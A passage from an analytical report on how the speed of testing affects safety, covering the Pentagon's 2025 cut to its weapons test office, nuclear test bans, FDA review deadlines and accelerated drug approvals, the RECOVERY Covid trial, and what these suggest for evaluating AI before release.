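| Civilians, according to a defence official | 82 | 30 | 63% |
| Civilians and military staff, according to the same official | 94 | 45 | 52% |

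The counts of authorised and filled posts are GAO's, as reported in Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). The official spoke to DefenseScoop. An authorised post can be vacant, which explains the gap between 126 and 106. Counting military staff makes the cut look smaller, because the order allowed 15 of them and the office had only 12. Some of the other differences may come from civilians on loan from the armed services, whom Hegseth sent back. None of the figures includes contractors.

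The number 45 is also easy to misread. In May 2025 it was the limit on civilian and military staff combined, but in GAO's breakdown it is the number of civilian posts alone in January 2026, after the office had regained some of what it had lost.

In its June 2026 review, GAO found that the cut had reduced the office's capacity to oversee weapons tests. Staff told the auditors that they had more programmes to watch, some in fields they didn't know well. They lost access to test data for about two months when a support contract stopped, and had less of the secure space needed for classified work. The office also lost its senior deputy directors, who had ranked roughly equal to two-star generals in dealings with the services, according to Military Times.

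DOT&E's list of programmes under oversight fell from 265 in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025. (POGO's figures are 251 and 152.) Some removals did no harm. In July 2025 the office dropped the M10 Booker, an armoured vehicle, because the Army had cancelled it. It also dropped a class of Navy refuelling ships that had completed its tests. The office dropped MAPS, a vehicle navigation system, because development had stabilised, but the Army still planned to test it with armoured brigades before deciding whether to field it with them.

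The biggest gap in oversight is among programmes on the "middle tier", a route that lets the services develop or field weapons quickly without the usual steps. In February 2026 DOT&E was overseeing 15 of roughly 110 such programmes. Staff feared that the services could use the route to avoid tests that the law requires. The cut can't fully explain the gap, because the law doesn't explicitly make DOT&E responsible for middle-tier programmes. Congress had already provided $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 to increase oversight of them.

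The Army may hurry even when DOT&E is watching, as it did with a new air defence radar called LTAMDS, which began on the middle tier. After trials in 2024, DOT&E judged the radar unsuitable because it was unreliable and took too long to set up and pack away. The Army still planned to send two prototypes to Guam in fiscal 2027, after trials that would leave out cybersecurity. It was hurrying to get a few radars into place rather than to finish the design, since it also delayed the decision on full-rate production by almost a year.

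### Has the cut made fielding faster or more dangerous?

The Pentagon justifies speed by arguing that waiting is dangerous too. "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk," Hegseth said in a November 2025 speech quoted by Military Times. A soldier whose new weapon arrives late has to fight with the old one. In the testing-time model, the harm from a week's delay therefore includes lost lives as well as lost money, so a shorter test makes sense if the new weapon is much better and a war is close.

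Critics reply that faults in weapons kill soldiers as well. Senator Jack Reed called the cut "reckless and damaging". In August 2026 Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross asked Hegseth to reverse it and complained that the Pentagon had provided no analysis to justify it, in a letter published by the Office of Senator Warren (2026). A former senior defence official was less worried, telling Defense One that the services do the testing themselves and that DOT&E gives a second opinion. The official thought lower testing standards would be a more serious problem than a smaller office.

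The evidence so far doesn't settle the dispute. GAO identified a risk, not a weapon that had reached troops with an undetected fault. In fiscal 2025, which ended four months after the order, DOT&E judged 16 of 26 sets of tests adequate, a share similar to that of the previous nine years. The weapons themselves did worse on effectiveness and suitability, but better on survivability:

| DOT&E's verdict | Fiscal 2025 | Previous nine years |
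|---|---|---|
| Effective | 4 of 11 (36%) | 89 of 167 (53%) |
| Suitable | 3 of 13 (23%) | 77 of 159 (48%) |
| Survivable | 6 of 12 (50%) | 40 of 132 (30%) |

With so few weapons, these differences could easily be due to chance, and engineers had designed most of the weapons long before the cut. More worryingly, in 10 of its 28 evaluation reports, the office couldn't judge at least one of these qualities because early fielding and early tests had not produced enough data. Officials who field a weapon at that stage don't know whether it works.

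There is also little reason to expect a large gain in speed. The Pentagon's own studies found that trouble carrying out tests was a minor cause of delay, so removing testers saves much time only if officials then approve faulty weapons. According to MeriTalk, GAO found that the middle-tier programmes it reviewed were ending without a weapon fit to field, although the Pentagon plans to spend at least $49 billion on 23 of the most expensive. Less oversight won't make an immature engine or sensor ready. GAO recommended that such programmes start with mature technology or develop the immature parts separately.

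Outsiders may find it harder to judge what happens next. In summer 2026 the Pentagon removed 25 years of unclassified test reports from public access, arguing that enemies could use AI to combine them into detailed lists of weaknesses (OECD, 2026, *Pentagon Removes Public Access to Weapons Testing Reports Over AI-Driven Security Risks*). The worry is reasonable, but the reports also let Congress and journalists see which weapons fail. On 17 August, POGO could still open the files on the Pentagon's website, although the links to them were gone.

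### Limiting tests by treaty

In 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The treaty greatly reduced radioactive fallout, but the three countries kept developing warheads by testing underground. The United States carried out about two-thirds of its roughly 1,000 tests after the treaty. In 1974 the Americans and Soviets agreed to limit underground tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the power of the Hiroshima bomb, and designers worked within the limit.

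Development slowed much more when explosive testing stopped. The United States ended its explosive tests in September 1992. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996, which forbids all nuclear explosions, has not entered into force, but most nuclear powers stopped testing around that time. The last completely new American warhead, the W88, entered service in the late 1980s. Since then American laboratories have mostly refurbished or modified older designs. In the 2000s they proposed a replacement warhead that they hoped to approve without an explosive test, but Congress stopped funding it.

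The end of the Cold War also reduced the demand for new warheads, so the halt in testing was not the only cause. Test limits also don't stop every kind of bomb. The United States dropped a simple uranium bomb on Hiroshima without first exploding one of that design. Compact thermonuclear warheads are much harder to get right, and designers relied on test explosions to find their flaws.

Banning nuclear tests made new warheads harder to field, because governments still wanted proof that a complicated design would work and tests had provided it. By contrast, a waiver makes a weapon easier to field because it removes the demand for proof along with the test. Whether less testing slows deployment or speeds it up therefore depends on whether the people in charge still insist on evidence.

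Simulation later replaced explosive tests for maintaining existing warheads. From the mid-1990s, the American laboratories built powerful computers and giant lasers, and ran experiments that compress plutonium without setting off a self-sustaining chain reaction. Scientists check their computer models against these experiments and the records of past explosions. Every year, the laboratory directors report whether they need a new explosive test.

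The models rely on records of past explosive tests, so they become less reliable the further a design departs from warheads the laboratories have already exploded. Still, the United States is developing a new warhead, the W93, and intends to approve it without an explosive test by staying close to proven designs. Better test infrastructure has therefore partly loosened the test ban's limit on new weapons.

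A similar limit on AI tests would be difficult to enforce. Seismometers in other countries can pick up an underground nuclear explosion, but nobody abroad would notice an evaluation suite running in a data centre. Such a limit would also stop developers from finding faults in systems they might release anyway.

### Does testing get military AI adopted sooner?

There is a respectable argument that testing speeds up the adoption of military AI, but little direct evidence that it has. Michèle Flournoy, Avril Haines and Gabrielle Chefitz made the argument in *Building Trust through Testing* (2020). Flournoy had been the Pentagon's policy chief, and Haines became America's intelligence director the following year. They wrote that commanders and operators won't use AI they don't trust, and that the Pentagon had designed its test methods for slow-changing systems rather than software that learns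 from data. They called for research into new test methods, better test beds and simulation, and continued testing after systems enter service.

Their argument works if doubt is what delays adoption. *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking*, a Federation of American Scientists memo that recommends more AI testing at the Pentagon, gives an example from a military research project on air combat. Test pilots could override the AI flying the aircraft, and they often did so too early because they distrusted its unfamiliar tactics. This is decent evidence that distrust limits the use of AI once people have it. It doesn't show that a good test score would have changed the pilots' minds, and pilots who watch an AI perform badly in a test may trust it even less.

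Purchasing figures suggest that buyers did not wait for better tests. The value of federal AI contracts rose by more than 1,200% between 2022 and 2023, mostly because of defence spending, according to the same memo. Yet the Pentagon still lacked standard, enforceable safety benchmarks for AI when the memo appeared. A contract's value is a poor measure of how much troops use the product, but the Pentagon was clearly willing to buy before it had such benchmarks. The memo's claim that benchmarks can make rapid buying more reliable is more modest than the claim Flournoy and her co-authors make.

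The Pentagon has built some AI testing infrastructure. Its digital and AI office developed JATIC, a shared collection of software for testing AI models. In February 2024, the Pentagon and the company Scale AI began a pilot to evaluate models for military use. These projects may help buyers reject poor models, which would save time later, but that doesn't necessarily mean buyers will approve good ones sooner.

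The Department of War's January 2026 strategy relies more on deadlines than on trust. It set the 30-day deadline for adopting new commercial models and launched seven leading projects whose first demonstrations were due by July 2026. One of these builds AI-enabled simulations. Another, Swarm Forge, brings combat units and technology companies together to try out new ways of fighting with AI and expand those that work. Both use testing to develop weapons and tactics faster.

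Under a fixed 30-day deadline, as in the testing-time model, a better test removes more faults but doesn't bring the deployment date forward. Better testing would speed up deployment of military AI only if testing was making the department miss its deadline. Even then, officials could ask the department's new board to waive any test that the law doesn't require, which is quicker than building a better one.

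Autonomous weapons have faced stricter requirements. The 2023 version of the Pentagon's directive on them requires realistic testing, and senior officials must review many of these weapons before development and again before fielding. The deputy secretary can waive the review when there is an urgent military need. Better test infrastructure could shorten the wait for a weapon that needs this review, if the review depends on test results and nobody asks for a waiver.

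DOT&E now also presents testing as a way to speed up fielding. In its fiscal 2025 report, the office says it plans to combine tests by contractors, developers and military users so it can find faults earlier and run fewer rounds of testing. GAO has long recommended something similar. But DOT&E also says testing AI and other new technology requires deep expertise, and its staff have told GAO that the 2025 cut left them without enough of it.

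## Did faster drug review make medicines less safe?

Faster review probably made some American medicines slightly less safe, although the studies disagree and one of the most careful finds no significant effect. The harm seems to come from decisions rushed through just before a deadline and from selling drugs before other countries have tried them. There is little sign that hiring more reviewers causes harm. Drugs are a useful comparison with weapons because nobody can buy a drug while its review is pending.

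### A gate that binds

The U.S. Code's *New drugs* section bars anyone from putting a new drug on the interstate market without approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The company must submit full reports of its studies on whether the drug is safe and effective. Congress has required evidence of safety since 1938 and evidence of effectiveness since 1962.

A drug's maker tests it, usually in three phases of trials on people, and FDA staff then check the results. A longer review therefore gives reviewers more time to think but doesn't by itself produce more data. The last phase commonly includes several thousand patients. Even so, trials normally miss side effects that strike one patient in 1,000, according to *Do Faster FDA Drug Reviews Adversely Affect Patient Safety?* by Grabowski and Wang. Some dangers become known only after a drug goes on sale, however careful the reviewers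 are.

By the late 1980s a typical drug took more than 12 years to get from the laboratory to approval, and the FDA's review accounted for 2.6 of them. Officials had little reason to hurry, because they would be blamed if they approved a drug that later proved dangerous, while patients who died waiting for a good drug were much less visible. AIDS activists drew attention to these deaths in the 1980s, and the agency began to move faster on drugs for deadly diseases.

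### More reviewers and a deadline

In 1992 Congress extended faster review to all new drugs with the Prescription Drug User Fee Act. Companies began to pay a fee with each application ($573,500 by fiscal 2004), and the FDA could spend the money only on reviewing new drugs. In return, the agency agreed to complete 90% of its reviews within six months for priority drugs, which promise a significant advance on existing treatments, and within 12 months, later cut to ten, for the rest. Officials can meet these deadlines without approving a drug, because they can answer "no" or "not yet".

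GAO found in *Food and Drug Administration* (2002) that the user fees paid for more reviewers and that approvals came sooner. In *Assessing the Impacts of the Prescription Drug User Fee Acts (PDUFA)*, Berndt, Gottschalk and colleagues attribute about two-thirds of the fall in approval times to the law, most of it in the first five years.

| Approval or review time | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
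| All new drugs, early 1990s and 2002 (Berndt and colleagues) | 24.2 months | 14.2 months |
| Standard drugs, by date of application (Grabowski and Wang) | 43 months | 19 months |
| Priority drugs, by date of application (Grabowski and Wang) | 29 months | 10 months |

The first row is the better guide because Grabowski and Wang's "before" group overrepresents slow cases. It contains only drugs that companies submitted before October 1992 and the FDA approved in 1992 or later, so it leaves out everything the agency had dealt with before 1992.

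Grabowski and Wang show the law's two effects on a graph of risk against review time. Hurrying reviews moves a drug along the curve, towards less time and more risk, while extra staff and money lower the whole curve. In the testing-time model, the remaining risk depends on k multiplied by t, the quality of scrutiny times its length. When t falls from 24.2 months to 14.2, the risk stays the same if reviewers do about 70% more work each month. They may have needed a smaller increase, because applications get no scrutiny while they wait in a queue, so shortening the queue doesn't make drugs less safe.

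The fees added less capacity than their size suggests. GAO also found that the law had contributed to heavier workloads and less training for reviewers, and to more of them leaving. By 2006 fees supplied 42.5% of the budget of the FDA's drug centre. A committee of the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, said the centre had used its growth largely to shorten reviews. The committee warned that limited resources could leave the agency slow to detect the risks of new drugs.

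### Side effects before and after

The simplest way to look for harm is to compare drugs approved before and after the law. *Era of faster FDA drug approval has also seen increased black-box warnings* (Frank et al., 2014) compares how often drugs from each period later received a new black-box warning, the FDA's most serious kind, or left the market for safety reasons. With up to 16 years of follow-up, 26.7% of drugs approved after the law had at least one of these outcomes, compared with 21.2% of those approved before it. The researchers collected data on 748 drugs approved between 1975 and 2009, of which 32 were withdrawn, according to The Hospitalist. Very few of those 32 had offered a clearly unique benefit.

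Frank and colleagues say they could not establish cause, and the comparison leaves many other explanations possible. The FDA may have become more willing to issue warnings, or companies may have been developing riskier kinds of drugs.

*The risk we bear* (Olson, 2008) examined how long review took for each of 310 drugs approved between 1990 and 2001. It controlled for how widely doctors prescribed the drugs, how novel they were and how ill the patients were. Average review times in this group fell from 31 months to under 17. A review ten months shorter was associated with 12% more reports of serious reactions in the first two years on the market, and 11% more reported deaths, according to *Faster new drug review is linked to more adverse drug reactions*, a summary by AHRQ, the government agency that helped fund the research. For the average drug in the study, that is about 37 more serious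 reactions and six more deaths.

Grabowski and Wang used the same kind of reports for 293 drugs approved between 1992 and 2002. Their main analysis found no significant link between review time and serious reactions, hospital stays or deaths, though their estimates were in the same direction as Olson's. In one version, a review one year shorter was associated with 1.2 more reported deaths per drug per year, compared with an average of 12. This increase of about 10% is close to Olson's figure, but Grabowski and Wang suspect that it was due to a few unusual drugs.

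The two studies are best read as weak evidence of a small effect. Both depend on voluntary reports from doctors and others, who may be more likely to report a reaction to a novel drug. Neither study can prove that the drug caused the reaction.

Grabowski and Wang found a larger and steadier effect from launching a drug in America first. A drug that had been on sale abroad for a year before its American launch had about 20 fewer serious reactions reported in America each year, compared with an average of 60. *Eliminating the U.S. drug lag* (Olson, 2013) found the same pattern in drugs approved between 1990 and 2004. Before the mid-1990s, most new drugs reached Europe and other markets first, and American regulators could learn from what happened to patients there. Faster approval helped to end that advantage. The resulting harm can occur even when reviewers are careful, because evidence from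 patients abroad doesn't yet exist when they review the application.

### Approvals just before the deadline

Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008), in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems*, tested more directly whether time pressure affected judgement by comparing the safety of drugs approved shortly before review deadlines with that of drugs approved at other times. Approvals clustered in the last weeks before the deadlines. Drugs approved in the final two months had 5.5 times the odds of a later safety withdrawal and 4.4 times the odds of a later black-box warning, compared with drugs approved at other times.

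FDA staff replied that the data contained errors and that the agency's own records didn't support the result. Carpenter and colleagues corrected the data and stood by their main conclusion. The original odds ratios were already too imprecise for their exact size to be reliable (the first could have been anything from 1.3 to 27.8). A longer study by Carpenter and other colleagues in 2012 again found more safety problems among drugs approved just before a deadline. It suggested that this happens because deadlines cut short the last stage of deliberation, when officials decide how to warn doctors about risks.

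Downing and colleagues (2017) reached a similar result with later drugs. They followed 222 drugs, approved between 2001 and 2010, for a median of 11.7 years. According to RAPS, an association of regulatory specialists, the FDA took 123 safety actions on them after approval: three withdrawals, 61 boxed warnings and 59 safety announcements. Drugs approved close to the deadline had 1.9 times the rate of such actions. Drugs approved in under 200 days had 0.46 times the rate of the others, HealthDay reports.

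The quickest reviews have the best safety record here, though they should have the worst if speed itself were the problem. This doesn't show that quick review makes a drug safer, because reviewers can approve a drug quickly when the evidence is clear and are likely to keep arguing over a doubtful one until the deadline. Difficult drugs could therefore explain some of the deadline effect too, and no study has assigned drugs to deadlines at random.

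Still, time pressure is a more likely cause of safety problems than extra capacity. After Olson controlled for review speed, whether a drug was reviewed under the user-fee system made little difference. Grabowski and Wang likewise found no general worsening in safety after the user-fee law took effect. Both results are evidence against the idea that industry money made reviewers lenient across the board. However, Olson's measure of speed doesn't separate time pressure from extra capacity, because a review can get shorter when an agency hires more people or when the same people do less.

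### What did patients gain?

Patients also gained from getting good drugs earlier. In *Cost-benefit analysis of the FDA*, Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2008) used drug sales to estimate that earlier access was worth $14 billion to $31 billion to patients and companies combined, which they converted to 140,000 to 310,000 years of life. They estimated the loss from unsafe drugs at no more than 56,000 years of life. To get that upper limit, they assumed that the law was responsible for every safety withdrawal since it passed and that no patient had benefited from the withdrawn drugs.

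The limit is less cautious than it looks, because the number of victims came from voluntary reports, which miss most cases. The most important drug on the list is Vioxx, a painkiller that Merck sold from 1999 until 2004, when the company withdrew it because it caused heart attacks. The reports implied 1,349 deaths. David Graham, an FDA scientist, and colleagues instead used records from a large Californian health insurer to estimate that Vioxx had caused 88,000 to 140,000 cases of serious heart disease in the United States. About 44% of such cases are fatal, which implies roughly 39,000 to 62,000 deaths. Another FDA official objected that these were the product of a mathematical model and not real deaths.

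| | Years of life |
|---|---|
| Gained from earlier access (Philipson and colleagues) | 140,000 to 310,000 |
| Lost to all withdrawn drugs, supposed upper limit (Philipson and colleagues) | 56,000 |
| Lost to Vioxx alone, using Graham's estimate and 16.2 years per death | 630,000 to 1,000,000 |

If Graham is right, the law would have cancelled the whole gain by causing only a fraction of the harm from Vioxx, somewhere between a seventh and a half. It is hard to say whether the law caused any of that harm. The FDA approved Vioxx after about six months, the limit for a priority drug. The trial that first showed the excess of heart attacks produced its results in 2000, so the FDA might have had that evidence before deciding if its review had taken two years or more. But the agency left Vioxx on sale for about four years after seeing the trial, so it might well have approved the drug anyway.

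The estimates therefore don't settle whether the law did more good than harm. But they show that studies of the average drug can miss most of the overall effect on patients, since the harm from one widely used drug can outweigh the benefits of hundreds of sound decisions.

### Two months instead of ten

In June 2025 the FDA promised a much bigger speedup. A drug with one of its new national priority vouchers would get a decision in one to two months instead of about 10 to 12. To qualify, a product had to serve at least one of five national priorities, such as meeting unmet medical needs, lowering prices or moving production to the United States. According to the FDA's *Commissioner's National Priority Voucher (CNPV) Pilot Program*, the legal standards for approval stayed the same.

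Part of the time saved comes from counting the one to two months from when the last part of the application arrives, since staff can read earlier parts before then. Even so, the FDA made some decisions very quickly, approving one cancer drug 44 days after filing and another after 55.

By November 2026 the FDA had awarded 22 vouchers and approved 12 of the drugs, several of them at least eight months sooner than usual, according to *FDA Reportedly Shelves Commissioner's National Priority Voucher Program* (McGovern, 2026). The approved drugs include the first gene therapy for an inherited form of deafness. Other approvals were less novel. The first approval, in December 2025, was meant to strengthen American antibiotic production, and another was for a higher dose of the weight-loss drug Wegovy.

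The user-fee law had combined deadlines with money for reviewers. The vouchers offered companies closer contact with staff, and a panel of senior officials would discuss each drug, but the FDA did not promise extra reviewers in its description of the programme. In March 2025 the health department had announced about 3,500 job cuts at the agency, though it said it would spare drug reviewers. Peter Stein, who used to run the FDA's Office of New Drugs, called the vouchers' timetable almost "an insult to the FDA reviewers", according to RAPS.

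Critics also worried about who was getting the vouchers. The consumer group CSPI (2026) found that ten of the 22 drugs belonged to companies that had made pricing deals with the White House. Senior leaders, many of whom reported directly to the commissioner, took part in choosing the drugs and in discussing their approval. A congressman complained that the programme was "shrouded in secrecy", according to BioSpace's *9 Months In, FDA’s New Priority Voucher Program Still Clouded With Uncertainty*. The FDA says that review teams still made independent recommendations and that the usual centre made the final decision. Even so, a reviewer with doubts may find it harder to ask for more time when the head of the agency has picked the drug.

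The FDA has awarded no vouchers since its commissioner, Marty Makary, left in May 2026. Reuters reported in November that the agency had shelved the programme, but the health department denies this. Career scientists again oversee the timetable for the nine drugs still in the programme, McGovern writes. The senior panel didn't vet the two most recently approved drugs. One of them, for pancreatic cancer, took about as long to approve as breakthrough cancer drugs usually do under older procedures, so the voucher may have saved little time.

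It is too early to know whether any of the quick decisions were mistakes. In Downing's study, the first safety action came a median of 4.2 years after approval, which would be 2030 for the earliest voucher drug. Half of the black-box warnings in Frank's data appeared after a drug had been on the market for 12 years.

### What carries over to AI

Faster drug review almost always lets a company sell its drug earlier, because the company must wait for the regulator's decision. American AI developers don't need similar approval to release a model, so hiring more evaluators would speed up a release only if the developer had chosen to wait for their evaluation.

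Competition also affects drug companies and AI developers differently. Drug companies race to be first with a new treatment, but a rival's quick approval neither forces nor allows them to test less, because every drug has to meet the same legal standard. An AI developer that sees a rival release early can cut its own tests short. The American drug record shows what happens when a regulator is under pressure, but not how far competitors would lower their standards if they judged the safety of their own products, so it probably understates the danger of a race among AI companies.

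The finding about going first applies more directly to AI. A company that releases a new kind of model before anyone else can't learn from what happened to other companies' users, however well it tests. A company six months behind can learn some of this from the leader's failures, if they become public.

The evidence on deadlines should also apply to AI, because deadlines affect the people making the decision, whatever the product. A government that made AI testing compulsory would come under pressure to promise quick answers, and the experience with drugs suggests paying for enough testers before making that promise. It would also help if testers who still had doubts on the last day could take longer without having to justify the delay to someone who wants the product released. The Department of War's 30-day target for adopting new commercial models looks more like the vouchers than the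 user-fee law, since it came after the department had halved its operational testing office.

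## What happened when drug trials themselves became quicker?

When drug trials became quicker, companies developed more treatments, and some reached patients years earlier. People with blood cancers seem to have benefited greatly, because the quick measurements used in their trials predicted survival well. For some other diseases the measurements were unreliable, and patients took expensive and occasionally dangerous drugs for years before anyone knew whether they worked. The user-fee law had only sped up officials' review of trial results, whereas shorter trials change the evidence that officials review.

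### Measuring something quicker

A surrogate endpoint is a quick measurement that stands in for the outcome patients care about, such as living longer or being able to walk. Cancer researchers often use tumour shrinkage or "progression-free survival", which is the time until the cancer grows or the patient dies.

Some surrogates are much better than others. The FDA accepts lower LDL cholesterol as grounds for ordinary approval because extensive evidence links it to fewer heart attacks and strokes. *Strengthening the FDA's Accelerated Approval Pathway* (Kaltenboeck, Ollendorf and Emond, 2026) says that a surrogate must both correlate with the disease and predict how the outcome will change after treatment. Fever correlates with infection, for example, but a pill that lowers a patient's temperature may do nothing about the infection.

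The FDA's accelerated approval route, which dates from the AIDS crisis, allows less certain surrogates for serious conditions with few good treatments. It works like this:

1. A company shows that its drug improves a surrogate that the FDA considers "reasonably likely" to predict a real benefit.
2. The FDA approves the drug for that use, and the company starts selling it.
3. The company runs a confirmatory trial to find out whether the benefit is real.
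4. If it is, the FDA converts the approval to a regular one. If not, the agency can withdraw the approval or ask the company to give it up.

The FDA granted 278 of these approvals between 1992 and 2021. They include early HIV drugs and imatinib, which transformed the treatment of one kind of leukaemia.

### How the length of trials steers research

Companies avoid projects that need long trials. Budish, Roin and Williams illustrate this in *Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research?* (2015) with two prostate cancer trials published in 2011. The trial of a treatment for cancer that had spread took three years. The trial of a treatment for cancer that had not spread took 18 years, because most of the patients lived a long time. A company paid for the short trial, and the US government's National Cancer Institute paid for the long one.

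A patent lasts 20 years, and companies usually file for it before the trials begin, so a long trial leaves them fewer years to sell the drug without competition. Managers may also be impatient. Budish and colleagues can't tell which reason matters more.

In data on cancer trials from 1973 to 2011, nearly 12,000 trials were open to patients whose cancer had spread to distant organs, about 10% of whom survive for five years. Only about 6,000 were open to patients with localised cancer, about 70% of whom survive that long. Roughly 500 trials aimed to prevent cancer. A rise of ten percentage points in the five-year survival rate went with about 9% fewer publicly funded trials and 13% fewer privately funded ones.

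Blood cancers help to rule out the possibility that this pattern exists just because early cancers offer fewer promising ideas. Doctors can check for remission in leukaemia by examining blood and bone marrow, and the FDA has long accepted remission as evidence that a drug works. Among approved drugs, 92% of those for blood cancers relied on surrogates, compared with 53% of those for other cancers.

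At the same survival rate, blood cancers had 112% more trials than other cancers. Adjusting for the years of life lost to each cancer reduces the gap to 59%. The gap appeared only among cancers that patients survive for longer; among those that kill quickly, where a surrogate saves little time, blood cancers and other cancers had similar numbers of trials. This pattern makes it less likely that blood cancers attract more research for some unrelated reason, such as being easier to study. Budish and colleagues estimate that each year taken off the time to market raises research investment by 7% to 23%.

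The extra research seems to have helped patients. Survival rates rose more for blood cancers than for other cancers between 1973 and 2003, again mainly where surrogates save the most time. If survival had risen as much for other cancers, Americans diagnosed in 2003 would have gained about 890,000 years of life in total. This rough estimate assumes that other cancers have surrogates as reliable as remission is in leukaemia.

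Drug trials are the best evidence that a faster test changes what gets developed. In the testing-time model, the system already exists, and a better test only affects when the developer releases it. Quicker drug trials also led companies to start projects they would otherwise have left alone. For example, developers of cervical cancer vaccines showed that the vaccines prevented infection with the virus that causes the cancer, so they didn't have to wait decades for cancers to appear.

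### How often did the early approvals hold up?

Less than half of a recent group of accelerated approvals for cancer drugs had led to a proven benefit after about six years. AACR's *Fewer Than Half of Accelerated Approval Drugs Showed Clinical Benefit* (2024) summarises a study in the medical journal JAMA by Ian Liu and colleagues, who followed 46 approvals from 2013 to 2017 for a median of 6.3 years:

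| What had happened | Approvals |
|---|---|
| Converted, with proof of longer life or better quality of life | 20 |
| Converted without that proof | 9 |
| Withdrawn | 10 |
| Confirmatory trial still going | 7 |

Only 14 of the 46 had been shown to lengthen life, according to RAPS (2024). Some of the others may also lengthen life, but patients in a trial's comparison group often switch to the new drug once their cancer grows, which can hide a difference in survival.

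The confirmatory trials often measured another surrogate. The FDA converted 48 accelerated approvals to regular approval between 2013 and 2023, and 40% of those conversions were based on overall survival. Most of the others were based on progression-free survival or tumour shrinkage, and one followed a negative trial. The 63% conversion rate therefore makes the original surrogates look more reliable than they were.

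Early approval looks better when measured by patients rather than by approvals. *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs* estimates that 178,708 people on Medicare, the American public insurance scheme for older people, took cancer drugs for uses that had only provisional approval. About 80% of them took a drug for a use that the FDA later converted to full approval, and 17% for a use that was later withdrawn. By 2020 the share taking a drug for a use that was later withdrawn had risen to 26%. Another study, which Kaltenboeck and colleagues cite, credits early access with 263,000 extra years of life among 911,000 cancer patients by 2022, an average of about three and a half months each.

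Surrogates also usually measure a drug's benefits but not its harms. In 2008 the FDA gave Avastin accelerated approval for advanced breast cancer because it delayed tumour growth. Four later trials failed to confirm a benefit, and deaths caused by the treatment were part of the reason patients didn't live longer. The FDA moved to withdraw the approval in late 2010, but the withdrawal took almost another year because the manufacturer appealed.

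### Aducanumab and the 2022 reform

The most disputed accelerated approval was for aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug that Biogen priced at $56,000 a year. The drug clears amyloid plaques, which are deposits of protein in the brain. Biogen already had trial results on whether it slowed patients' decline, and the FDA's outside advisers voted against ordinary approval because of those results. In June 2021 the agency gave the drug accelerated approval anyway, based on its effect on plaque, and three of the advisers resigned.

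A surrogate is most useful when nobody has had time to measure the real outcome. Here researchers had already measured it, and the FDA relied on the surrogate after those results were disappointing. Medicare then limited coverage because it was unsure that removing plaque helped patients. Biogen abandoned the drug in 2024 and ended the confirmatory trial early, so it remained unclear whether the drug helped patients.

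The FDA had also been lenient about how much a surrogate had to improve. In 2016 it approved Exondys 51 for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a disease in which the body can't make enough of a muscle protein. Key staff thought patients would need at least 10% of the normal level to benefit, and the trials showed less than 1%. Sarepta, the manufacturer, missed its deadline for confirming the benefit but still sells the drug. In November 2025 it published confirmatory results for two of its similar drugs, and neither had significantly improved patients' ability to climb stairs.

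Companies have little reason to hurry a trial that could lead to their drug being withdrawn. Once a drug is on sale, patients also have less reason to join a trial in which they might not receive it. In 2022 the health department's inspector general found that 35 of 104 drugs with unfinished confirmatory trials had missed their original completion dates. That December, Congress let the FDA require companies to have the confirmatory trial under way before approval, and gave it a faster procedure for withdrawing drugs.

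Some evidence supports starting confirmatory trials earlier. *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines* finds that these trials finished sooner if companies had begun them before accelerated approval. The comparison isn't randomised, so companies that start early may be better organised in other ways.

In January 2025 the FDA said in draft guidance that it "generally intends" to require confirmatory trials to be underway before accelerated approval, according to Gibson Dunn's *FDA to Require Confirmatory Trials Be Underway Prior to Accelerated Approval* (2025). The company must have begun enrolling patients, set a reasonable completion date and made progress towards it. For cancer drugs the agency now prefers randomised trials to trials without a comparison group, and labels must explain that the benefit is uncertain. Clinical Leader (2026) reports that the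 FDA has also tightened its definition of "unmet medical need", which a drug must address to qualify.

The agency still makes exceptions. In September 2025 it gave accelerated approval, based on knee strength, to a drug for Barth syndrome, which affects fewer than 150 living Americans. The manufacturer had until early 2026 to start enrolling patients in a confirmatory trial. With so few patients, a strict rule might have left them without a drug.

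Withdrawals have become more common. The FDA withdrew six accelerated approvals for cancer uses between 1999 and 2021, and 25 more by early 2026. The reform does not explain all of the increase, because the agency had begun removing unproven uses before Congress acted. But when a company contested the withdrawal of a blood cancer drug under the new procedure, the case took seven months, compared with 30 months for an earlier dispute over a drug to prevent premature birth.

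### A fast trial without a surrogate

British researchers showed during the Covid-19 pandemic that a trial can be fast and still measure the outcome that matters. Their trial, RECOVERY, enrolled its first patient on 19 March 2020. Within 13 weeks it had shown that one cheap drug saved lives and that another, which doctors were using widely, did not.

RECOVERY was a platform trial, meaning it tested several treatments at once and could add or drop them along the way. It began with four, and a central system randomly assigned patients to one of them or to usual care alone. All the treatments shared one usual-care group, which was about twice the size of each treatment group. A trial like this with 2,000 patients on each of four drugs and 4,000 on usual care needs 12,000 patients. Four separate trials would need about 21,000 for the same precision.

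The researchers kept hospitals' work to a minimum. Staff filled in a single follow-up form for each patient, and the main outcome was death from any cause within 28 days. Patients and doctors knew which drug each patient was getting, but that is unlikely to distort a count of deaths.

James Lind Library's *The RECOVERY trial platform* attributes the fast recruitment partly to the National Health Service's existing research network, which already had research nurses in place. The researchers wrote the protocol in two days and enrolled the first patient nine days later. RECOVERY recruited 13% of all Covid patients in British hospitals during the first wave.

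By 8 June the trial had 11,303 patients. Horby, Lim and colleagues (2021) give the final results for dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, and *Current COVID-19 treatments* gives those for hydroxychloroquine, a malaria drug:

| Deaths within 28 days | With the drug | Usual care |
|---|---|---|
| Dexamethasone, all patients | 22.9% | 25.7% |
| Dexamethasone, patients on a ventilator | 29.3% | 41.4% |
| Dexamethasone, patients on oxygen only | 23.3% | 26.2% |
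| Dexamethasone, patients without breathing support | 17.8% | 14.0% |
| Hydroxychloroquine, all patients | 27.0% | 25.0% |

Overall, dexamethasone prevented about three deaths per 100 patients, an effect that a small trial could easily have missed. Before the trial, many guidelines advised against steroids for Covid, yet in some places up to half of patients received them. Doctors also learned not to give the drug to patients who needed no help with breathing, since those patients got no benefit and may have done worse.

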